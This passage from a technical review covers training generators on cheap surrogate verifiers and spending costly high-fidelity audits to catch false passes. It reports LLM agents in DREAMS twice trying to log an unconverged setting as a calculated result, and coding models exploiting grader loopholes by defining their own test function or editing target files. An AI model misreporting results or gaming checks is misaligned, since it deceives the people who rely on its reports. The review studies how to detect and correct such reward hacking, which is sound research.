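| Reactor control | 15 | 3 |
| Deliveries of perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59%. When the team stopped the system from developing new surrogates, the final improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.2% on the network problem and from 656% to 430% on the optical device. Three runs per setting is very few, but the other changes the team tried, such as keeping only one surrogate, also made the results worse.

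A surrogate may not save anything, even when a real evaluation is required. Using a conventional Gaussian process to select candidates for real evaluation by the similarity of their code worked worse than using no surrogate on four of the five problems. None of these experiments updated the language model's parameters, so they don't show whether the surrogate could be refreshed fast enough during training, when those parameters are changing.

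### Agents that work around the checks

Running the high-fidelity simulation still leaves room for exploitation, because someone has to choose its settings. *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a team of language-model agents to plan and run DFT calculations. In one task, the agents calculated how much the energy of carbon monoxide on platinum depends on where the molecule sits. This requires tests to find settings precise enough that refining them further hardly changes the answer.

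When one of these tests did not converge on a value, the agents twice tried to record their preferred setting as a calculated result. Automated checks on the origin of each number rejected both attempts. A longer test later showed that the setting should have been about 19% higher.

Without the checks, the agents got within 0.2% of a human expert's answer, averaged over at least three runs, but completed only 81% of the 26 essential steps correctly. Some tests had not converged, and the agents carried on with settings that looked reasonable. The final answer was close partly because errors in different calculations cancelled out. With the checks, all the steps succeeded and the error was 0.1%, but the agents used about 13 times as many input tokens (the units of text that a language model reads).

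This suggests that training on a reward based only on the final number would reinforce faulty steps along with correct ones, because the agents without checks would have earned almost full marks. These agents were already trained, so this was not reward hacking during training.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Several studies from 2026 found that training can tolerate an unreliable verifier. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to write short programs while adding noise to the rewards. The average validation score stayed within one percentage point of the score without noise when the noise rate was up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The confidence intervals include larger losses, and the researchers don't claim a general threshold.

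*Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers an explanation based on $J$, the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect outputs it accepts. If $J$ is positive, correct outputs receive more reward on average, and noise mainly slows learning. If $J$ is zero, correct and incorrect outputs receive the same average reward. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced this boundary.

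The four-class example shows why this reasoning works for random errors. Its filter accepts half of the true claims and one in 80 of the false ones, so $J$ is about 0.49. Suppose the filter instead made errors at random, at the same rates, with a new draw each time it scored a claim. The average reward would then be 0.5 for every true claim and 0.0125 for every false one. The table compares the share of true claims after training in the two cases, both with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.

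| $e^k$ | Same errors every time | Fresh random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 96% |
| No limit | 91% | 100% |

Random errors slow training at first, but no false claim is reliably accepted, and no kind of true claim disappears. With fixed errors, one in eleven accepted claims remains a false pass however long training continues. $J$ is the same in both cases, so a team can't use it to predict which outcome to expect.

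*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested fixed patterns of verifier error. On a relatively simple task, some patterns only delayed learning, while others made it level off or collapse. Neither the overall error rate nor $J$ predicted the outcome well. The researchers specified the patterns by hand, and real verifiers may combine several kinds of error.

Surrogates normally make systematic errors. A machine-learned potential with fixed parameters gives the same crystal the same energy every time, and it often makes similar errors on similar crystals. The results for random noise are therefore weak evidence that training on a surrogate is safe.

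But some systematic errors matter much less than others. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. The accepted wrong answer was different for every problem in one version and the same for all 64 in another. The verifier's error rate was the same in both versions, and about 13% of the answers it accepted before training were wrong.

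The share fell to 2.5% with different wrong answers. With the same wrong answer everywhere, it ended at 16% on average, but the runs varied too much to count this as a clear increase. At triple the learning rate, the share in the same-answer version rose by 60 percentage points, while the share with different answers still fell. Both versions got worse at the highest learning rates.

The difference between the two versions came from the parameters that the problems share. If a particular wrong answer passes on only one problem, updates from the other 63 make it less likely everywhere. No updates do this if the answer passes on every problem. When the team gave each problem its own copy of the model, the difference disappeared.

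This may explain why studies of language models disagree. Li and colleagues cite a comparison of test suites suggesting that a trained model's wrong programs were ones the original model already wrote. The errors in those test suites were specific to individual tasks. In a study where training amplified cheating, the model could edit the test file, which worked on every task. Li and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because nobody has measured how widely the errors in those studies were shared across tasks.

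The crystal experiments fit the same pattern. Repacking a single element works for many metals, so a generator can learn it as a general strategy, but an error on one unusual compound is much harder to exploit. If this carries over to large generators, a potential with a low average error could be riskier to train on than a less accurate one with scattered errors.

A team can't tell from the rewards alone which situation it is in. Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, even a complete record of the training doesn't help detect false passes. The verifier gives the same rewards whether or not some accepted outputs are wrong, so the record has the same distribution in both cases. For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer false passes without risking the loss of correct outputs. Finding the false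 passes requires information from outside the verifier, such as high-fidelity checks on some of the accepted candidates.

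## How to spend costly checks during training

A team that trains a generator on a surrogate's score needs some high-fidelity checks during training, but it usually doesn't have the compute for many. Running DFT on even 5% of the structures that Prakash and colleagues' crystal generator produced during training would take 72,000 core-hours, at 30 core-hours per structure. How much the checks help depends on which candidates the team selects and how the results change the training.

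### Why the surrogate's own record can't help

As the previous section mentioned, Moya and colleagues proved that a complete record of training on a verifier's rewards doesn't help detect false passes. Suppose a surrogate accepts two families of crystals, A and B, and gives every accepted crystal a reward of 1. In one scenario only family A is really stable, and in another only family B is. Training never uses the true stability, so with the same random numbers it would produce the same crystals, rewards and parameter updates in both scenarios.

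The same is true of a scenario in which both families are stable. A monitor that uses only the record must raise an alarm equally often whether or not there are false passes, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Even when false passes are known to exist, the monitor can't identify them. Any guess about a particular accepted crystal is right in one scenario and wrong in the other, so the monitor errs at least half the time in at least one scenario.

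Trying to control the false passes without identifying them fails for a similar reason, because an update that makes family B less likely removes false passes in one scenario and good crystals in the other.

The common penalty for moving away from the original model limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, but it doesn't solve this problem. If the divergence is at most 0.02, the probability of a false pass can still rise, though by no more than 10 percentage points.

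The proofs show that no guarantee can cover every scenario. But a team that knows some chemistry can exclude many of them, as Prakash and colleagues did when they recognised repacked metals as a loophole.

Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output. The impossibility results hold without this assumption, because allowing false rejections only adds scenarios, but the remedies depend on it more heavily. Without false rejections, every accepted output is either correct or a false pass, so replacing false passes while keeping the acceptance rate constant must produce more correct outputs. The total number of correct outputs can fall if the verifier does make false rejections, because correct outputs that it rejects can disappear at the same time.

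Researchers have tried four ways of using high-fidelity results in training: auditing outputs at random, auditing particular groups of outputs, correcting the parameter update, and using the low-fidelity model only to reduce noise. The experiments below come from code, toy tasks and robotics, and none used DFT, molecular dynamics or CFD as the high-fidelity check.

### Random audits with a weighted correction

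The simplest design checks each candidate with a fixed probability $p$. Let $s$ be the surrogate's score and $y$ the costly result, and let $A$ be 1 if the team checks the candidate and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$r=s+\frac{A}{p}\,(y-s).$$

This applies the inverse-probability weighting from the section on false rejections to the surrogate's error. On average $A/p$ is 1, so the average reward is $y$, however inaccurate the surrogate is.

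For a false pass with $s=1$, $y=0$ and $p=0.05$, the reward is 1 in the 95% of cases where nobody checks it and $1-1/0.05=-19$ in the other 5%. The mean is $0.95\times1+0.05\times(-19)=0$, which is the right reward, but the variance is 19.

In general, the variance is $(y-s)^2(1-p)/p$, so the noise falls only on candidates that the surrogate misjudges. With $p = 0.05$, a surrogate that is off by 0.1 adds a variance of only 0.19. Without the surrogate, a team could give $y/p$ to each checked candidate and zero to the rest. That reward is also right on average, but a true claim would earn 20 in 5% of cases and nothing in the rest. With the surrogate, the noise falls on the surrogate's mistakes instead of on all the true claims, which helps if the mistakes are few.

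The average is correct only over many batches. If a batch of 64 candidates contains six false passes, the audit has about a 26% chance of catching at least one. Otherwise, all six earn full reward.

Failed simulations also limit the weighted correction. CFD returned no score for most of the requests in WingBench. A wing that always crashes the mesher has no $y$, so the correction can't fix the surrogate's score for it, no matter how often the team selects it for an audit.

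### How normalisation undoes the correction

Many training programs adjust the reward before using it. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, generates several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

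Subtracting the average does no harm, because an average of unbiased rewards is still unbiased. The problem comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which a reward of −19 greatly increases within its own group.

Suppose a group has four false passes, which score 1, and four rejected candidates, which score 0. For simplicity, the team audits only the passes, each with probability 0.05. If the team catches none, each false pass has an advantage of +0.94. If it catches one, the rewards are −19, three 1s and four 0s, so the caught pass has an advantage of −2.47 and the other three false passes still have +0.44 each.

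The −19 must keep its full size to balance the 95% of cases in which a false pass earns 1, but dividing by the standard deviation shrinks it. Averaged over all possible audits, a false pass in this group has an advantage of about +0.70. The advantage should be zero, since all eight candidates have a true reward of zero. The audits have removed only a quarter of the undeserved advantage.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that an advantage in a group of $K$ can never fall below $-(K-1)/\sqrt K$, which is −2.47 for a group of eight, so increasing the penalty can't compensate. They also saw the effect when training on a coding task called Countdown-Code, where the weighted correction reduced false passes to 0.82% of responses when the program only subtracted the average, and to 19.06% when it also divided by the standard deviation. Each figure comes from a single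 run.

The program can avoid this problem either by leaving out the division or by normalising first and correcting the advantages afterwards. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed the second method in 2026 for coding agents. It computes a group's advantages twice, once from the cheap rewards and once from the costly ones, and adds the difference divided by the audit probability. This keeps the correction unbiased, but the team has to check every pass in an audited group.

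### Auditing the groups where false passes gain most

Li and colleagues chose audits by how much an uncaught false pass would influence training, and gave up on an unbiased correction. Their method relies on the fact that a pass earns a larger advantage when few other responses to the same prompt pass. If $k$ of $K$ responses pass and the rest earn the same lower reward, the advantage of each pass is

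$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}.$$

If only one sample in a group of 16 passes the low-fidelity check, its advantage is 3.75. With eight passes, each has an advantage of 0.97, and with 15, each has only 0.25. Groups with few passes also need few checks. The program therefore audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until it has checked a set fraction of all the passes in the batch.

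The method also sets the reward for a false pass caught by an audit. If this equals the reward for an ordinary failure, the audited group may have no effect on the model. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are false passes with a reward of 3.5 and the other 12 are failures with a reward of 0.5. If the audit lowers the four to 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Meanwhile, unaudited groups that contain false passes continue to make them more common.

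Li and colleagues instead give a caught false pass a reward of $2b-a$, where $a$ is the reward for passing and $b$ the reward for failing. Here that is −2.5, which is as far below the failure reward as the passing reward is above it. The false passes in the example then have an advantage of −1.68 instead of +1.68, so the audited group pushes the model away from them as strongly as it would otherwise have pushed it towards them. For a surrogate with rewards of 1 and 0, the penalty would be −1.

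### Results on programming problems

The main test used programming problems from the website LeetCode and a language model with 4 billion parameters. The cheap check had a loophole because the grader would run a test function defined by the response itself. The costly check was the problem's real test suite. Li and colleagues began with a model that already exploited the loophole in 24.2% of its responses, and trained it for 40 more steps of 256 responses each. They audited a third of the passing responses, except where the table says otherwise. The table shows the share of responses in the last ten steps that passed only through the loophole, given as a range where there were three runs.

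| Passes audited | Reward if caught | False passes at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% |
| Single responses at random | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% |
| Whole groups in random order | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0–0.2% |
| Every pass | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% |
| Every pass | −2.5 | 0% |

The targeted audits nearly eliminated the false passes within about ten steps. They used 1,314 to 1,385 checks per run, about half as many as either kind of random audit, because the number of checks allowed was a share of the passes, and the number of passes fell. If each check had been a simulation of 30 core-hours, a run would have needed about 40,000 core-hours, compared with 307,000 for checking every response.

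The random audits in this table are a weak comparison because they used the same penalty without weighting it. A false pass with a one-third chance of an audit earns $\tfrac23\times3.5+\tfrac13\times(-2.5)=1.5$ on average, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, so it is unsurprising that the behaviour spread. With a penalty of −11.5 and 40% of passes audited, random audits of single responses eliminated nearly all the false passes in one run and left 13.7% in another.

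The penalty for a caught false pass mattered as much as the choice of which groups to audit. In runs that audited, at every step, the eight groups with the fewest passes, false passes ended at 46.4% when a caught one received a reward of 0.5 and at 0.04% when it received −2.5. Each figure comes from a single run.

Auditing 20% of the passes worked in both runs where it was tried, but with 10% the false passes ended at 40% and 45%, because there were too few audited groups to outweigh the rest. Multiplying the audited groups' corrections by 3.1 solved the problem in one run, and so did the unbiased correction by Sakib and colleagues. A team whose check is a long simulation can probably audit only a similarly small share of passes, and weighting seems to be necessary at that level.

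### What the noise costs

The comparison is fairer on Countdown-Code, where Li and colleagues tested properly weighted corrections with about the same number of checks. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can cheat by changing the target in its own solution file. The team audited 28% of the passes. The table shows how far each method's accuracy on new problems fell below that of the targeted audits, over three runs.

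| Method | False passes at the end | Accuracy below targeted audits |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted correction for single responses | under 1% | 6.1 to 11.8 points |
| Weighted correction for whole groups | 0.4–2.2% | 8.0 to 11.5 points |
| Check every pass | not over 0.2% in the run with a published rate | −2.1 to 2.2 points |

In the last row, the range runs from 2.2 points below the targeted audits to 2.1 points above them. Checking every pass took more than three times as many checks as the targeted audits for about the same accuracy.

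Both weighted corrections have the same average effect as checking every pass, so their lower accuracy must come from noise in individual updates or from how they distributed the audits. In one run, Li and colleagues gave groups with fewer passes a higher chance of an audit and adjusted the weights to match. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the correction unbiased. In the LeetCode test, the weighted correction for whole groups did about as well as the targeted audits.

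Applying the targeted method to crystals would take some adaptation. A generator that works without prompts has no natural groups, so the team would have to define them, for example by asking for several crystals with the same elements. They would also need to set a threshold on the surrogate's continuous score to count passes. Li and colleagues used a costly check that was fast and reliable. They warn that a check with blind spots would push the model towards them, which is a concern with DFT.

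### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues leave the reward from the low-fidelity check unchanged and add a separate correction to the parameter update. The program uses the audits to estimate $h$, the direction that increases the probability of false passes fastest. It weights each audited false pass by one divided by its audit probability, so the estimate is unbiased if every accepted output has some chance of an audit.

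Moving directly against $h$ could also make correct outputs less likely, because the two kinds often have features in common. The program therefore removes the part of $h$ that lies along the reward gradient $g$, the direction that increases acceptance fastest. If $h_\perp$ is what remains, the update is

$$g-\lambda\,h_\perp ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Since $h_\perp$ is at right angles to $g$, a small step changes the acceptance rate just as much as it would without the correction. If the verifier makes no false rejections, any probability that the correction takes from false passes must go to correct outputs. Moya and colleagues call the method *projected audit correction*.

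For example, let $g=(1,0)$ and $h=(0.6,0.8)$. A step of size $\eta$ along $g$ raises acceptance by $\eta$, of which $0.6\eta$ is false passes and $0.4\eta$ is correct outputs. The part of $h$ at right angles to $g$ is $(0,0.8)$, so with $\lambda=1$ the update becomes $(1,-0.8)$. Acceptance still rises by $\eta$, but false passes now fall by $0.04\eta$ and correct outputs rise by $1.04\eta$. With $\lambda$ below about 0.94, false passes would still increase, but more slowly than without the correction. If $h$ pointed in the same direction as $g$, it would have no part at right angles to $g$, and the correction would do nothing.

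The team tested the method on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying it produced a false pass. The table shows results on new prompts after 20 rounds of training, with five runs per setting.

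| Training | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Verifier reward only | 2.2% |
| Correction, every accepted response audited | 97.2% |
| Correction, a quarter of accepted responses audited | 95.2% |

Without the correction, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses, so its reward did not show that almost all of them were wrong. The method did nearly as well with a quarter of the audits, but this was an easy case because there was one main way to cheat and every audited false pass was evidence of it. A potential with many unrelated errors would probably need more audits.

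The method did much worse when Li and colleagues tried it on Countdown-Code. The original rule made the model collapse within one step, so they adapted the projection to their optimiser, Adam, which rescales each parameter's update. False passes then rose to 64.8%, compared with a final rate of 15.2% without the projection. Each result comes from a single run, and the original guarantees don't hold for the adapted version. The results still show a risk of keeping the low-fidelity reward, because every step continues to reinforce false passes and the correction has to outweigh that.

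### Cheap simulations that only reduce noise

The methods so far start from the low-fidelity reward and correct it. *Multi-fidelity policy gradients* instead start from the high-fidelity simulation and use the low-fidelity one as a control variate, the technique applied to averages in an earlier section. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) develops the method for robots, where a run is a sequence of movements.

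For each costly run $i$, let $X_i^H$ be the quantity whose gradient tells the program how to change the policy. It adds up the log-probability of each action, weighted by the reward that followed. A matching cheap run gives $X_i^L$, and a much larger set of separate cheap runs gives the cheap average $\hat\mu^L$. With $n$ costly runs, the estimated gradient is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\Big[X_i^H+c\,\big(X_i^L-\hat\mu^L\big)\Big].$$

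As with the averages, a fixed $c$ adds no bias. If the low-fidelity average is known precisely, the best $c$ multiplies the variance of the bracketed quantity by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between matched runs.

The two runs in a pair therefore need to be as similar as possible. The program starts both simulators in the same state and uses the same random numbers to choose actions. The runs still drift apart because the simulators respond differently. Liu and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, training converges to a policy that no small change would improve, to first order, in the high-fidelity environment. A higher correlation between the paired runs improves the guaranteed convergence rate.

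The experiments used simulated robot tasks, with 20 runs per setting. When the simulators differed mildly to moderately and the low-fidelity data weren't harmful, the method was the only one compared that consistently improved on training with high-fidelity data alone. When the low-fidelity data were harmful, its performance fell the least. Methods that trained directly on low-fidelity data sometimes did very well, but they could also fail badly.

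### Using the same idea for single candidates

Pairing is easier for crystals and wings, because the surrogate and the simulator can score the same candidate. The estimator then becomes a generalised version of the weighted correction, with the reward

$$r=\beta s+\frac{A}{p}\,(y-\beta s).$$

The average is still $y$ for any fixed $\beta$. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the weighted correction from before, and $\beta=0$ ignores the surrogate. Adjusting $\beta$ helps when the surrogate gets worse during training. Suppose half of the accepted candidates have become false passes and $p$ is 0.05. The audits then add an average variance of 9.5 to an accepted candidate's reward with $\beta=1$, and 4.75 with $\beta=0.5$.

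With this formula, a surrogate can be useful even if its scores are backwards. If $s=-y$ for every candidate, setting $\beta=-1$ makes $\beta s$ equal to $y$, and the reward has no noise. Liu and colleagues tested a similar case on a robot task by making the low-fidelity reward the negative of the high-fidelity one, and the method remained effective. A policy trained on that low-fidelity reward alone would learn the opposite of the intended task. But the program has to learn the right coefficient from paired results, and no single coefficient suits all candidates if the surrogate's errors vary from one family to another.

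### Larger robot tasks and a physical arm

The first version used a simple training algorithm that needs complete runs. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from short segments of runs and uses each batch several times. An earlier attempt simply replaced the original algorithm with PPO, and sometimes did worse than PPO trained on high-fidelity data alone.

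One reason was that paired runs drifted apart over time, which weakened their correlation. The new version regularly resets the paired low-fidelity simulation to a state recorded in the high-fidelity one. The separate low-fidelity runs don't get these resets, so the two sets of low-fidelity runs can have different averages, and the correction may no longer be zero on average. Liu and colleagues accepted possible bias in exchange for less noise, much as in the targeted audits.

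The other reason was that a badly estimated coefficient can add more noise than it removes. The program now monitors the uncertainty of its estimates and uses only high-fidelity data when the evidence for using the low-fidelity data is weak. The measured correlation also depends on whether the program compares individual steps or whole episodes. On a physical robot arm, events such as grasping an object happened at different times in the two environments, and the correlation was only about 0.17 for steps but about 0.6 for episodes. By the formula above, these correspond to variance reductions of about 3% and 36%.

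In simulated walking tasks, the method did better than PPO trained only on costly data in nearly all settings and was never clearly worse. On the hardest task, with the smallest budgets, it matched PPO trained on 16 times as much costly data. On the physical arm, it learned stably from only four real episodes per update, without human demonstrations. Here the costly source was scarce, unlike the test suites in the coding experiments, but the simulator was a physical model of the same robot. A learned surrogate may lose its correlation with the costly check much faster as the generator moves away from the surrogate's training data.

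### Recovering true claims that the surrogate rejects

The targeted audits and the projected correction apply the costly check only to outputs that the low-fidelity stage accepts. They can remove false passes but can't recover false rejections, because a rejected true claim never gets the check that would raise its reward.

The previous section's example with four kinds of claim shows the difference. The table uses the same training strength, $e^k=100$. Its last two columns assume weighted audits and use each claim's average reward, which leaves out the noise.

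| Kind of claim | Before training | Surrogate only | Audits of passes | Audits of passes and rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, accepted | 10% | 84.1% | 91.7% | 48.1% |
| True, rejected | 10% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 48.1% |
| False, accepted | 1% | 8.4% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| False, rejected | 79% | 6.6% | 7.2% | 3.8% |

Auditing only the claims that the surrogate passes almost eliminates false passes and raises the share of true claims from 85% to 93%. But true claims that the surrogate rejects still nearly disappear. When the audits also include rejected claims, the true claims that the surrogate rejects become as common as those it passes.

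In this example, one reject in nine is true before training, compared with about one in 900 in the first section's worked example. At that lower rate, with 64 rejects per batch and an audit probability of 5%, audits would find a true reject about three times in a run of 750 batches. Each would receive a reward of 20, and the generator would have to learn from those three events alone. Sampling more heavily near the surrogate's threshold, as in the earlier stratified audit, would help if most of the true rejects are there.
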